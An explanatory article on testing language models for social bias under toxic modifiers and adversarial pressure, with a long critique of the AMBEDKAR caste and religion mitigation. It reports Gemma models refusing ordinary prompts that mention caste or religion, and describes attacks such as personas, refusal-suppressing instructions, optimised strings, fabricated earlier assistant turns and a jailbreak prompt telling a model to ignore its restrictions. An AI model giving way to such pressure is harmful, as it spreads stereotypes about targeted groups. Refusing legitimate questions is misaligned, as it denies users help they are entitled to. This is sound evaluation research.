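|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, group A | 4% | 20% | 16 points | |
| Before, group B | 3% | 9% | 6 points | 10 points |
| After, group A | 1% | 12% | 11 points | |
| After, group B | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 9 points |

The average of the four rates falls by more than half, from 9% to 4.25%, and a developer could truthfully report that every rate went down. The interaction falls by only one point, or 10%. Harmful agreement is rarer after the mitigation, but an insult still increases it far more when attached to group A.

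The result changes again if the tester compares ratios. Before mitigation, the insult multiplied the rate of harmful agreement by 5 for group A and by 3 for group B. After mitigation, it multiplied the rate by 12 for A and still by 3 for B, so the disparity grew on this scale. Percentage points are better for estimating how many more harmful answers users will see, while ratios can vary widely when the starting rates are close to zero. A tester should choose the scale before running the test and publish all four rates, so that readers can calculate the result on the other scale. Readers also need the rates because a mitigation could bring the interaction to zero by making the answers about group B worse.

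Measuring an interaction requires a large sample because the estimate combines the errors in four rates. With 200 independent answers behind each rate, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point interaction is about 7.7 points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 points. The change from 10 to 9 points would be far too small to detect. Answers that share a sentence frame are not independent, so the tester should estimate the error by resampling whole frames.

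The judge can also create an interaction that is not in the answers. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) tested a toxicity classifier on very negative to very positive sentences about seven groups. For women, the classifier's "identity attack" score fell from 1.00 on very negative sentences to 0 on positive ones. For two other groups, it was still 0.99 on very positive sentences. Such a judge would label harmless answers about some groups as attacks, but not equally harmless answers about women. A tester can check for this by giving the judge the same answers with only the group changed.

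### Choosing the modifiers

If a model associates laziness with group A, a stereotype-specific word such as "lazy" should increase harmful agreement more for A than for group B, while a general insult such as "stupid" should affect both groups about equally. If both words have a stronger effect for A, the model probably accepts abuse of A more readily in general, and removing one stereotype would not fix that.

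Testers should decide which words belong to which group before seeing any results, because afterwards they can easily find a stereotype to fit almost any difference. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), which tests nine types of bias, takes its pairings from social science research. For caste, it pairs "pure" with Brahmins and "polluted" with Chamars, a Dalit caste. The list also has to suit the society in question. For example, *AMBEDKAR* (2025), which tests a mitigation for India, covers 136 castes and six religions.

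Some words can describe only certain groups. Marchiori Manerba and colleagues left out stereotypes about bodies because some referred to body parts of only one gender. In a crossed design, the tester has to drop such a word for all groups or replace it.

### Searching for stereotype cues automatically

A list that people write will miss associations that only the model has. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, search for what they call stereotype cues, adjectives and nouns that lead a model to guess a particular group. They start with candidate words, which GPT-4 helped to compile, and put each into simple sentences that leave the person's group open. For each word, they average the model's probabilities for the possible groups over all the sentences and calculate the entropy,

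$$H = -\sum_i \bar{p}_i \log_2 \bar{p}_i,$$

where $\bar{p}_i$ is the average probability of group $i$. With two groups, a word that leaves the model undecided has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that makes it 95% sure of one group has an entropy of about 0.29. The search keeps the five words with the lowest entropy.

For gender in Llama 3.1 8B, the five adjectives the search found were "gentle", "nurturing", "sensitive", "soft" and "sweet". None is an insult, because the search selects words that point to a group, whether or not they are derogatory. For nationality it found "warmongering", "imperialist", "tribal", "underdeveloped" and "primitive", which are closer to toxic modifiers. For religion it found "extremist" but also "monastic", which does fit some religions better than others. The search is a good source of candidates, but a person still has to decide which are toxic and which associations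 are stereotypes.

Low entropy can also be misleading, because a model that predicts "male" for nearly everyone will have low entropy for every word, including neutral ones. A tester can correct for this by measuring how much the prediction for each word differs from the prediction for a neutral word, which is the same logic as the interaction.

Lin and colleagues use the cues to identify which values entering the model's final layer contribute most to biased guesses, then set those values to a constant to reduce bias. Their forward method traces guesses from a cue to a group, and their backward method traces differences in the cues that a model predicts for different groups. On the gender items of StereoSet, Llama 3.1 preferred the stereotype 77.3% of the time, against an ideal of 50%. The forward method reduced this to 68.8% and the backward method to 69.8%.

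On BBQ, the backward method raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 54.5% to 74.5% on questions that lacked the facts needed for an answer, and lowered it only from 91.2% to 89.0% on questions that included them. Asking the model to identify invalid assumptions before answering raised accuracy to 87.7% on the questions without enough facts, but lowered it to 73.0% on the others.

The largest gains were on WinoBias, where a model chooses a pronoun for a person in a given occupation. The table shows the gap in percentage points between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped choices. In the last column, the researchers took the first word from each group of candidates instead of searching.

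| Model | Method | No mitigation | With cue search | Without cue search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Forward | 25.3 | 5.1 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Backward | 25.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Forward | 91.4 | 18.7 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Backward | 91.4 | 3.0 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Forward | 22.5 | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Backward | 22.5 | 12.4 | 27.8 |

The search clearly helped in three of the six cases and made little or no difference in two. In the sixth, the forward method on Llama 3.2, the result was slightly better without it. The StereoSet results for religion, among the best in the paper, should be read with some caution because there were too few items to keep separate sets for tuning and testing. None of these benchmarks adds insults to prompts. To show that the mitigation withstands toxic modifiers, a tester would need to run the crossed design on the edited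 model, using words that were not used to choose which values to fix.

### FLEX: pressure added to questions a model had answered fairly

A hostile user can do more than insert a word. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FLEX*, converted items from three bias benchmarks into multiple-choice questions that name two groups and also offer "not enough information", which is always correct. They kept only questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly, then added text or changed the wording to induce bias. The changes belong to three families:

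- **Personas** tell the model to answer as a certain kind of person, in one example with a derogatory adjective attached to a nationality.
- **Competing instructions** discourage refusals or give the model a role or second task that conflicts with its safety training.
- **Rewording** introduces typos, synonyms or paraphrases, or presses the model to choose between the two groups.

Jung and colleagues tried each change on GPT-3.5 five times and discarded it if the model still answered fairly at least three times. This left 3,145 items, each with one change. They define attack success rate as the share of a model's originally correct answers that become wrong.

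| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, FLEX | Success rate, personas | Success rate, instructions | Success rate, rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 78.4% | 12.1% | 6.4% | 25.5% |
| Solar 10.7B | 76.7% | 51.9% | 37.8% | 41.9% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 36.5% | 23.5% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.5% | 42.0% | 13.1% | 17.5% | 22.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 29.2% | 8.2% | 93.7% | 72.4% | 77.0% |

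Accuracy on the original questions was a poor predictor of robustness. Llama 3 8B did much better than Llama 2 13B on those questions but worse on FLEX. Llama 2's low attack success rates are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear, because they exclude the questions it originally got wrong, which were more than half of the total.

GPT-4o's results show why a control is necessary. Competing instructions turned 6.4% of its correct answers into wrong ones, yet its overall accuracy on those items rose from 91.3% to 91.5%, so about as many answers must have changed from wrong to right. Jung and colleagues ran the model at a setting that makes its answers vary, so some of the 6.4% is probably due to chance. Asking the original questions twice, as a control, would have shown how much. Rewording harmed GPT-4o more than personas or competing instructions did, although some of the rewording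 was as mild as a typo.

The success rates also don't estimate how often models fail in general, because Jung and colleagues chose changes that worked on GPT-3.5. FLEX shows that pressure makes models abandon correct answers. It doesn't show whether insults or other kinds of pressure do this more often for some groups, because it doesn't run each change on a matched question about another group.

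### CoBia: a biased claim in the model's own earlier answers

Many programming interfaces let users submit a whole conversation, including the turns attributed to the model. In *CoBia*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner (2025) used this to fabricate a turn in which the model made a derogatory claim about a group, then asked a follow-up question that took the claim for granted. Their dataset has 2,841 pairs, each matching one of 112 groups with a negative description. They presented each conversation both as separate turns and as one block of text, and counted a model as biased on a pair if either version produced a biased answer.

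CoBia describes a model that rejects the follow-up question as able to "recover" from the fabricated claim. This is unrelated to the recovery rate for hidden group names. A high recovery rate in CoBia's sense is good, whereas correctly guessing a hidden group can be a sign of bias.

Llama 3.3 70B gave biased answers to 19.6% of direct questions and 85.5% of those asked after the fabricated conversation. GPT-4o mini rose from 17.5% to 49.7%, and Gemma 2 27B from 2.3% to 27.2%. Part of each increase comes from giving the model two chances to fail, but for Llama 3.3 the separate-turns version alone reached 77.1%. Nikeghbal and colleagues describe these figures as stress-test results and warn against reading them as rates ordinary users would encounter.

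The design doesn't isolate the effect of the biased claim, because the fabricated conversation is also much longer than the direct question and ends with a more leading request. A matched conversation in which the model's earlier turns contain only neutral descriptions would show how much of the increase comes from the claim. Bias was highest for national origin, but each group came with a different description, so that result may reflect the descriptions as much as the groups. Testing the same claims with every group would help separate the two effects.

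CoBia also shows that a judge model can easily mistake hostile language for bias. The main judge rated Gemma 2 as biased 64.9% of the time under a well-known jailbreak prompt that tells the model to ignore its restrictions. Another judge, which checked only whether an answer logically agreed with the biased claim, gave such answers much lower scores. When the two judges disagreed on jailbreak answers, the majority of human annotators sided with the logical judge 83% of the time. Many of the answers were offensive but not biased against the targeted group.

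### Differences between bias types, model sizes and stages of training

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Large Language Model Vulnerabilities to Social Bias Attacks*, compared ten models on 100 prompts each about race, gender and religion. They used three kinds of attack: instructions to begin with agreement, instructions that rule out refusal, and a string of text found by an optimisation procedure. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was biased. The table gives the percentage of biased answers without an attack and the highest percentage under any of the three attacks.

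| Model | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4 → 11 | 18 → 26 | 11 → 21 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 23 → 39 | 32 → 46 | 16 → 66 |
| Vicuna 7B | 33 → 52 | 40 → 63 | 42 → 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 29 → 53 | 42 → 52 | 38 → 58 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 55 → 88 | 58 → 83 | 63 → 90 |
| GPT-4 | 0 → 3 | 7 → 14 | 0 → 4 |

In Zhao and colleagues' tests of ten models, gender bias was often the highest without an attack, but attacks increased it more than racial or religious bias only in GPT-4. The largest increase was for religion in four models and for race in another four, while all three rose equally in GPT-3.5. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that models are generally more vulnerable to attacks on gender than on race or religion. The prompts also differed for each type of bias, so even these increases may reflect the prompts more than the types of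 bias.

The optimised strings did not transfer well between gender and race prompts. Zhao and colleagues applied strings they had developed on gender prompts to race prompts, and the reverse. They report that the strings still made biased answers more likely in most cases, but the rate of biased answers was higher than with no attack in only nine of the 20 comparisons.

Getting GPT-4 to answer was much easier than getting it to give a biased answer. When told to begin with agreement, it answered 77% of the race prompts without a refusal phrase, up from 35%, but only 2% of its answers were biased. A defensive reminder that Zhao and colleagues wrote for this kind of attack cut the share of answers without a refusal phrase to 32%, but the share of biased answers stayed at 2%. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would therefore have made the reminder appear to reduce bias substantially.

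The evidence on model size is mixed. Without an attack, Llama 2 13B gave more biased answers than the 7B version on all three types (24% against 18% for gender), and the Pythia models showed a similar but smaller trend. Nikeghbal and colleagues found no clear relationship across five sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the 32B model was the safest. Hong and colleagues found that larger Qwen 2.5 models challenged stereotypes for longer. Developers can't assume that a result for one size will hold for another.

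Fine-tuning usually reduced bias, but not always under attack. Without fine-tuning, the base Llama 2 7B model gave biased answers to 59% of ordinary race prompts. The fine-tuned chat version did so for 4%, and the attacks raised its rate to no more than 11%. For Falcon, fine-tuning reduced biased answers about religion from 40% to 16%. With an optimised string added, however, the fine-tuned model gave biased answers 66% of the time and the base model 60%.

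The choice of judge could change some of these conclusions. For one Llama 2 chat model, GPT-4 rated 18% of the answers to ordinary gender prompts as biased, and 22% to 26% under the attacks. Human annotators rated 31% as biased without an attack and 18% to 21% with one. Zhao and colleagues found no statistically significant difference overall between GPT-4 and the annotators, but here their ratings disagree on whether the attacks increased bias.

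## Measuring identity recovery, with a test on caste and religion

In a recovery test, the tester takes a real sentence that names a social group, hides the name, and counts how often the model fills it in correctly. This avoids having to judge whether an answer is biased, which two judges can disagree about. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used such a test for *AMBEDKAR*, a mitigation for bias in the Indian context that they released in September 2025. They do not seem to have published a revised version since, as *Safety Alignment Illusion* still cited the original preprint in August 2026.

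The method is named after B. R. Ambedkar, the main architect of India's constitution. Ambedkar was a Dalit, a member of the castes that rank lowest in a hereditary social order headed by Brahmins. These broad ranks contain many smaller communities, some of which are traditionally associated with an occupation, as the Valmikis are with sanitation work. Articles 14 to 17 of the constitution guarantee equality before the law, forbid caste discrimination and abolish "untouchability", the practice of excluding Dalits from ordinary social life.

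### Masked passages from Indian news

The test passages come mainly from English-language Indian news, with Hindi translations. They cover six religions and 136 castes and communities, of which 69 are Hindu, 27 Muslim, 16 Buddhist, 13 Jain and 11 Sikh. Christians appear as a single group. Some passages repeat a stereotype and others are neutral reporting, because the researchers wanted a mixture close to the text a deployed model receives.

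One passage describes an alleged plot to recruit young people from an unnamed community for terrorist attacks. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the missing word, it answered "Muslim". To see whether the association depended on the original phrasing, they also had it rewrite the passage and fill in the word, and it again wrote "Muslim".

If a model restores $m$ of $n$ hidden names, its recovery rate is

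$$R = \frac{m}{n}.$$

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this the identity inference rate and use it as a proxy for bias. They reason that a model that keeps supplying the same group in a stereotyped context must have learned the association from its training text.

### A decoding method that compares opposite contexts

AMBEDKAR doesn't change the weights of the model it corrects. It pairs that model, the draft model, with a verifier, a second model that the researchers fine-tuned on questions and answers about Articles 14 to 17. The arrangement comes from speculative decoding, a way to save time by letting a small model draft text that a larger one checks. Here the purpose of the check is fairness, and it works as follows:

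1. The draft model proposes five candidates for the next token.
2. A program makes a second copy of the passage in which important context words become their opposites, while the group name stays hidden.
3. The verifier considers each candidate in both copies and measures how far its predictions differ between them.
4. The method writes the candidate with the best score and moves on to the next token.

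The score rewards candidates that are likely and penalises those that depend on the context words:

$$S(c) = \log D(c \mid x) - \alpha \, \text{JSD}\big(V(c \mid x),\, V(c \mid x')\big).$$

Here $c$ is a candidate, $x$ is the passage so far, and $x'$ is the copy with reversed words. $D$ is the draft model's probabilities and $V$ is the verifier's. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. In the mathematical appendix, the researchers calculate the divergence by adding $c$ to both $x$ and $x'$ and comparing the verifier's predictions for what comes next.

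In one of their examples, the draft model on its own fills the gap with "Dalit" when the passage contains "discriminated" and with "Brahmin" when it contains "privileged". The score can change this choice. As an invented example, suppose the draft model gives "Dalit" a probability of 0.60 and the neutral word "local" 0.20, with divergences of 0.30 and 0.01. With $\alpha = 2$, the scores are −1.11 for "Dalit" and −1.63 for "local", so the method still writes "Dalit". With $\alpha = 5$, they are −2.01 and −1.66, so it writes "local".

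The researchers' pseudocode omits the formula's first term. It picks the candidate with the lowest divergence, however unlikely that candidate is, which should remove more group names but produce clumsier sentences. Anyone reproducing the results needs to know which version generated them. Either version can only choose among the draft model's candidates, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if every candidate is biased.

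The verifier is another weak point. The main text gives the number of training examples as 10,000, but the appendix gives it as 5,000. Several answers in the printed sample don't address the question. For instance, the answer to a question about what Article 14 prohibits is that it permits reasonable classification. Before this training, the verifier ranked dominant castes higher in sentences of praise and marginalised castes higher in sentences about crime. The researchers warn of "bias laundering", in which a biased verifier makes biased text appear to have passed a fairness check.

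They also offer a guarantee that an imperfect verifier does limited damage. If its estimated probabilities differ from the true ones by a total of at most $\eta$, the chosen token should have a divergence at most $4\eta\log 2$ above the best available. The proof assumes that a small change in a distribution changes the divergence by at most $\log 2$ times the size of that change. This is false when some probabilities are near zero. For example, if the reference distribution puts all its probability on the second of two words, moving the other distribution from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.01) changes the divergence by 0.028, which exceeds the assumed limit of 0.014. Even a correct bound would apply only to the verifier's own measure of consistency, which may not match what people regard as bias.

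### Results for three pairs of models

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried one pair of models from the same family and two mixed pairs. Averaging the recovery rates they print for the six religions gives these results:

| Draft model | Verifier | Draft model alone | With AMBEDKAR | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Large | 37.9% | 20.2% | 17.7 points | 47% |
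| GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 3B | 33.6% | 9.3% | 24.3 points | 72% |
| OpenHathi 7B | GPT-OSS 20B | 36.8% | 24.0% | 12.8 points | 35% |

For religion, the paper's headline result is a mean reduction of 26.41 points, or 77.23%, for mixed pairs, which is more than the printed rates show for either mixed pair. The reported reduction of 17.68 points for the same-family pair matches the printed rates. For caste, the same-family pair had the larger reduction, 23.06 points compared with 15.06 for mixed pairs, so a tester can't assume that the best pair for one kind of identity is the best for another.

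The averages also don't show the large differences between religions. With OpenHathi, a model built for Indian languages, recovery fell from 60% to 20% for Hindus and from 40% to 32% for Muslims. The improvement for Muslims was about a fifth of that for Hindus, in percentage points.

The method reduced recovery less in Hindi (41%) than in English (52%), which the researchers attribute to noise from translation. That is plausible but needs checking, because a translated item may no longer contain the contrast it was written to test. *Lost in Translation* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to check all 2,497 of its translated items for this problem, and it included rewordings as control edits. Both steps would make AMBEDKAR's comparison between the languages more convincing.

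Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give four examples of the method's output, three of which still name Dalits. In one, a sentence about people who wrongly claim that a group cannot succeed in professional jobs becomes "All Dalits are exceptionally successful in professional fields." In another, the words are scrambled. A recovery test would count the name "Dalits" before and after, so it would not detect the false generalisation or the broken grammar.

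### Which parts of the method matter

An ablation removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. The table gives the mean recovery rates, converted to percentages.

| Configuration | Religion | Caste |
|---|---|---|
| Draft model alone | 75% | 54% |
| Trained verifier, no comparison of contexts | 58% | 40% |
| Comparison of contexts, untrained verifier | 37% | 31% |
| Both, with a simple difference in probability | 35% | 32% |
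| Trained verifier with KL divergence | 25% | 15% |
| Both, with Jensen-Shannon divergence | 24% | 15% |

Most of the reduction in identity recovery comes from comparing opposite contexts, which on its own cuts recovery for religion by 38 points, compared with 17 for training the verifier. Training still helps, but only with a good divergence measure. With the simple difference in probability, a trained verifier did no better on caste than an untrained one.

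Replacing Jensen-Shannon divergence with KL divergence, which is older and less stable, barely changes the means. The researchers mark the KL configuration as having no reversed passages, but a divergence needs two contexts to compare, so they may have mislabelled it.

The test lacks a control that chooses at random among the five candidates. Such a method would also restore fewer names, since it would often skip the most likely word. Including it would show how much of the reduction comes from avoiding context-dependent words and how much from avoiding likely ones. A paraphrase serves as the same kind of control in a test of identity swaps.

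### The test with flipped identities and insults

One of the thirty questions and answers about the method in the appendix addresses, in a single paragraph, prompts designed to elicit bias. In its example, a student of an unnamed caste is denied admission, and the flipped versions call the student a Brahmin or a Dalit. GPT-4o "recovered caste identity with 83% accuracy", and AMBEDKAR reduced the rate to 28%. When the prompts also contained toxic modifiers such as "lazy" and "violent", AMBEDKAR reduced stereotype reinforcement by about 45% relative to the baseline. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say these results suggest resilience, and they describe long-tail attacks as an open problem.

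The fall from 83% to 28% is 55 percentage points, or 66% in relative terms. The paragraph leaves out several facts that affect how much confidence this result deserves.

The 95% margin of error on 28% is about 9 percentage points with 100 independent prompts, but about 20 points with only 20 prompts.

GPT-4o is not the draft model in any of the three pairs. Another table in the appendix gives GPT-4o a bias score of 37.4 with AMBEDKAR and 72.5 without it. But that table also lists GPT-4o with PPLM, which needs a model's gradients and, according to the paper, is unsuitable for closed models like this one. The 28% might therefore come from GPT-4o with a verifier, or from a different and weaker draft model, in which case part of the fall would reflect the change of model.

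Once the flip puts "Dalit" in the prompt, there is no hidden name left to recover. The researchers may have kept the name masked and used the flipped versions only to check the answers, which would measure inference. Or they may have let the model continue the flipped prompt and counted how often it repeated the caste, which would mostly measure copying.

How to interpret the 28% rate depends on how many options the model had. If it had to choose between Brahmin and Dalit, 28% is well below the 50% expected by chance, but its answers would still carry information about caste, because reversing them would make 72% correct. If it could name any caste or none, 28% might mean that it usually named none.

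The paragraph leaves out who or what decided that an answer reinforced a stereotype. It also gives no starting rate, so a relative fall of 45% could be from 80% to 44% or from 10% to 5.5%. Without results for the same prompts with neutral modifiers, readers can't separate the effect of the insults from the effect of naming a caste.

Another problem is that the test changes identity, while AMBEDKAR's decoding step reverses context words and leaves identity alone. Given a prompt about a Dalit student who was denied admission, the step would compare that student with a Dalit student who was granted admission, not with a Brahmin student. The method could still help when identities are flipped, and success there would be a stronger result because the method wasn't designed for it. However, another answer in the appendix describes the method as swapping "Dalit" and "Brahmin" in the input. If the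 researchers used that variant here, the test made the same edit that the mitigation corrects for.

### Correct guesses from facts, wrong guesses from stereotypes

The recovery rate counts every restored name as a sign of bias, but some passages make the name obvious. One test sentence describes Punjab becoming a state called Khalistan for an unnamed religious group. GPT-4o filled in "Sikh", which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues list as a biased answer because it ties a whole religion to a separatist movement. But Khalistan is the name of a proposed Sikh state, and a reader who knows Indian politics would give the same answer. Another test sentence describes a village where barbers refuse to cut one community's hair. "Dalits" is the likely answer because Dalits face this form of exclusion, and a model that couldn't supply it would be worse at recognising caste discrimination.

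Other sentences contain no fact that settles the person's identity. One describes a bomb in a city market and a suspect with possible links to extremists. GPT-4o described the suspect as Muslim, which comes from an association rather than from anything in the text. The recovery rate gives this guess the same weight as the one about Khalistan.

If the suspect in the original report were Hindu, GPT-4o's answer would be wrong and add nothing to $m$, so the model would appear less biased. A stereotype is most harmful when it leads to a false conclusion about someone, but the recovery rate leaves out those cases. Conversely, a model that correctly identifies a Dalit professor from details in a profile has resisted a stereotype, but its score gets worse.

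This probably explains an odd result in the paper. GPT-4o restored 79% of the hidden names for Hindus, while GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, restored 54.5%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues infer that larger models amplify bias. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o understands the passages better and knows more about India. Both could be true, and we can't distinguish them using the recovery rate.

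A low recovery rate for a particular caste is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model is less biased about that caste, or it could itself result from bias, because a model that rarely mentions a group will also rarely restore its name. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 had high scores for Brahmins, while DeepSeek V3 had low scores for two marginalised castes, Valmikis and Chamars. *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models* (Zaveri and Shah, 2025) tested occupations across all of India's districts and found that people from marginalised castes were significantly underrepresented, so the low scores for Valmikis and Chamars may be a result of bias.

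Suppressing group names can also do harm. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), a small audit that gives no sample size, asked three models to polish texts by or about people who identified as Dalit. Gemini removed the word from an email by a "Dalit researcher" and kept the surname. Grok was more likely to keep both. The audit treats the deletion as erasing an identity the person had chosen to state, but a recovery test would reward a model for such deletions.

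### Chance, base rates and a reference reader

A recovery rate means little without the rate expected from random guessing. With six religions and equal numbers of passages about each, a random guess is right about 17% of the time. With 136 castes, it is right less than 1% of the time. If a model's recovery rate fell from 60% to 25%, it would be close to chance for religion but still far above chance for caste.

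Real passages don't divide equally between groups, and models have favourite answers. If $p_k$ is the share of passages whose hidden name is group $k$, and $q_k$ is the share of the model's guesses that name that group, then a model that ignored the text would be right at a rate of

$$R_{\text{chance}} = \sum_k p_k q_k.$$

Suppose 60% of the hidden names are "Muslim" and 40% are "Hindu", and a model guesses "Muslim" 70% of the time. If it guessed at that rate without reading the passages, it would be right on 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 54% of them. A recovery rate of 60% is therefore only 6 points higher than the model would get without using the context.

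Recovery rates for single groups are even more sensitive to a model's overuse of one answer. A model that always writes "Muslim" has a recovery rate of 100% for Muslims and 0% for everyone else. The tester should therefore publish how often the model named each group next to how often that group was the correct answer. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) makes this comparison with census data. In India, Gemini's estimates of the Hindu and Muslim shares of the population were within half a percentage point of the census. In Nepal, GLM-4.7 assigned 31.7% of people to the Chhetri group, whose actual share is 16.6%. Testers can detect overuse of a group's name from these figures without judging any individual record.

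The census is a reference for how often a model should name a group across a population, but it can't show whether a guess about a given passage was reasonable. To judge that, a tester can give the same masked passages to people who know the region, or train a simple classifier on similar passages, and use their recovery rate to estimate how much the text reveals. If informed readers restore 58% of the names and the model restores 60%, the model has recovered little more than the text reveals.

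Human readers have stereotypes too, and some would also assume the bombing suspect is Muslim. It is safer to have several people sort the passages before the test by whether the facts establish the person's group. A correct answer shows reading comprehension when the facts establish the group. When they don't, the model should decline to guess, or at least spread its guesses in line with the base rates, and a strong preference for one group is evidence of a stereotype even if the guess is correct.

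Recent work on caste classification shows how much a model can infer without any stereotyped text. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) had models sort people in Indian records into four caste categories. Gemini 3.0 Flash was right for 75.3% of people in land records from Bihar but only 57.7% of village heads in Rajasthan. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* points out that names reveal caste more in some regions and communities than in others, which may explain the gap. The same model could therefore have different recovery rates on news from two Indian states without being more biased about either.

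This knowledge has legitimate uses, such as measuring whether a public programme reaches all castes. It also lets a model discriminate when nobody has mentioned caste. A recovery rate measures how well a model can infer caste. Testers have to measure separately whether the model acts on that inference, for example by comparing its decisions about people with different surnames.

### An example with 200 passages

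Suppose a tester runs 200 masked passages through an invented model before and after a mitigation.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passages where the model names a group | 160 | 60 |
| Correct names | 120 | 45 |
| Wrong names | 40 | 15 |
| Passages where it names no group | 40 | 140 |
| Recovery rate | 60% | 22.5% |
| Accuracy when it guesses | 75% | 75% |

The recovery rate falls by 37.5 percentage points, or 62.5% in relative terms, which looks like a large improvement. But the recovery rate is the product of two quantities. If $g$ is the number of passages where the model names a group,

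$$\frac{m}{n} = \frac{g}{n} \times \frac{m}{g}.$$

This is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 before the mitigation and 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.225 after it. The whole reduction comes from the model guessing less often, since 75% of its guesses are correct in both cases.

A developer may only want the model to leave out group names that nobody asked for. This is useful in news summaries, but the benefit is doubtful when the model screens job applicants. Identity information often stays inside a model after debiasing, so the model can still infer an applicant's caste and use it without mentioning it.

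A forced choice would help to settle this. The tester makes the mitigated model choose a group from a list for each of the 140 passages where it named none. If it is right on about 75% of them, the mitigation has trained the model not to name groups it can still identify. If it does no better than chance, the mitigation has probably removed more than its tendency to name groups. For models whose probabilities are available, the tester can compare the probabilities of the group names directly instead of forcing an answer.

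The unchanged 75% could also be misleading, because the two figures describe different passages and the mitigated model may guess only when the answer is easy. Suppose that before the mitigation the model was right on 57 of the 60 passages where it still guesses. Its accuracy on those passages has then fallen from 95% to 75%, so the mitigation did weaken its inferences. The tester should always compare accuracy before and after mitigation on the same passages.

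Wrong answers should be counted separately, because a fall from 60% to 22.5% does not show how many of them match a stereotype. If 20 of the 40 wrong names matched a stereotype before the mitigation, and 12 of the 15 did afterwards, then stereotyped errors fell from 10% to 6% of all passages but rose from 50% to 80% of the errors. The model makes fewer mistakes about groups, but a larger share of those mistakes follow the stereotype.

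### Caste bias in newer models

Most of the models in the AMBEDKAR study were small or already old in 2025. Later studies measure caste stereotypes differently, but they leave little doubt that the stereotypes persist in newer models.

*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) adapts the BBQ questions so that a person's characteristics imply their group without naming it. On questions that don't give enough information to answer, the open-weight models showed more bias on caste than on any other dimension, with an average score of 0.60. A score of zero would mean no lean towards the stereotype. Their caste scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.71 for Llama-3.3-70B. Naming the caste lowered the bias but did not remove it, and GPT-OSS-120B still scored 0.41. When caste was implied, two closed models scored lower than the open-weight models, with Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.15.

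Bias in the open-weight models nearly disappeared when the question supplied the relevant facts, with scores of 0.03 to 0.14 for implied castes. The models thus seem to rely on caste mainly when evidence is missing. Many masked passages lack such evidence, which is one reason to separate out the passages whose facts determine the answer.

*Sima AIunty* (2026) had models rate possible marriage partners from the point of view of a traditional family of a given caste. The ratings followed the caste hierarchy. The models might only have been playing the assigned role, so the researchers added an instruction to ignore caste and refuse biased viewpoints. Differences between castes persisted. In Llama, the instruction reduced the advantage of partners from the same caste, but partners from closer castes still scored higher than those from more distant ones.

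The pattern was simpler in two small models. Ratings from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model depended on the candidate's caste, while ratings from the 3-billion-parameter BharatGPT depended on the evaluator's. *Sima AIunty* suggests that small models may lack the capacity to relate two castes to each other. A tester who changed only the candidate's caste would have missed the effect in BharatGPT.

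A broader benchmark, *FairI Tales* (2025), tested 14 models on scenarios built from 20,000 templates and found strong negative bias against marginalised Indian identities. The models had difficulty reducing this bias even when the prompt asked them to justify their decisions.

*IndiCASA* (2025) reports that Gemma models often refused prompts that mentioned caste or religion directly. In the output that could be scored, Gemma-2 9B still had a caste bias score of 27.3, between 17.1 for the much smaller Gemma-3 1B and 32.5 for Phi-3.5-mini. A recovery test would count each refusal as a name not restored, so Gemma could get an excellent score and still have the stereotypes that *IndiCASA* measured.

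The results also depend on the language. *AmchiBias* (2026), a study of stereotypes in the Indian state of Goa, tested five smaller models on pairs of sentences, where choosing at random would score 50%. In English, the models preferred the caste stereotype 53.5% to 67.3% of the time, and the preference was statistically significant for three of them. In Konkani, the local language, three Indian-language models scored near or below chance, from 43.6% to 51.5%. This may be because Konkani has its own names for castes, such as "Bamon" for Brahmin, that were rare in the models' training data. A model that doesn't recognise a caste's name can't stereotype the caste, but it may start to when its Konkani improves.

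A single answer per prompt can hide how strong a model's bias is. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues argue in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* that most research has measured representational bias in single responses. They audited GPT-4 Turbo on caste and religion to find out how deep the bias goes. The equivalent for a recovery test is to sample the model's answer to each passage many times. A model that writes "Dalit" in 55 of 100 samples and one that writes it in all 100 could give the same single answer, but the second would need much more mitigation.

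The audit by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate compared how Grok, Gemini and Claude completed sentences about jobs. For the head of a research lab, all three chose surnames associated with dominant castes. For a person who removes human waste by hand, a practice that India has outlawed but not ended, Grok chose "Ramesh Valmiki", whose surname comes from a community long forced into that work. Gemini and Claude chose names less clearly linked to that community.

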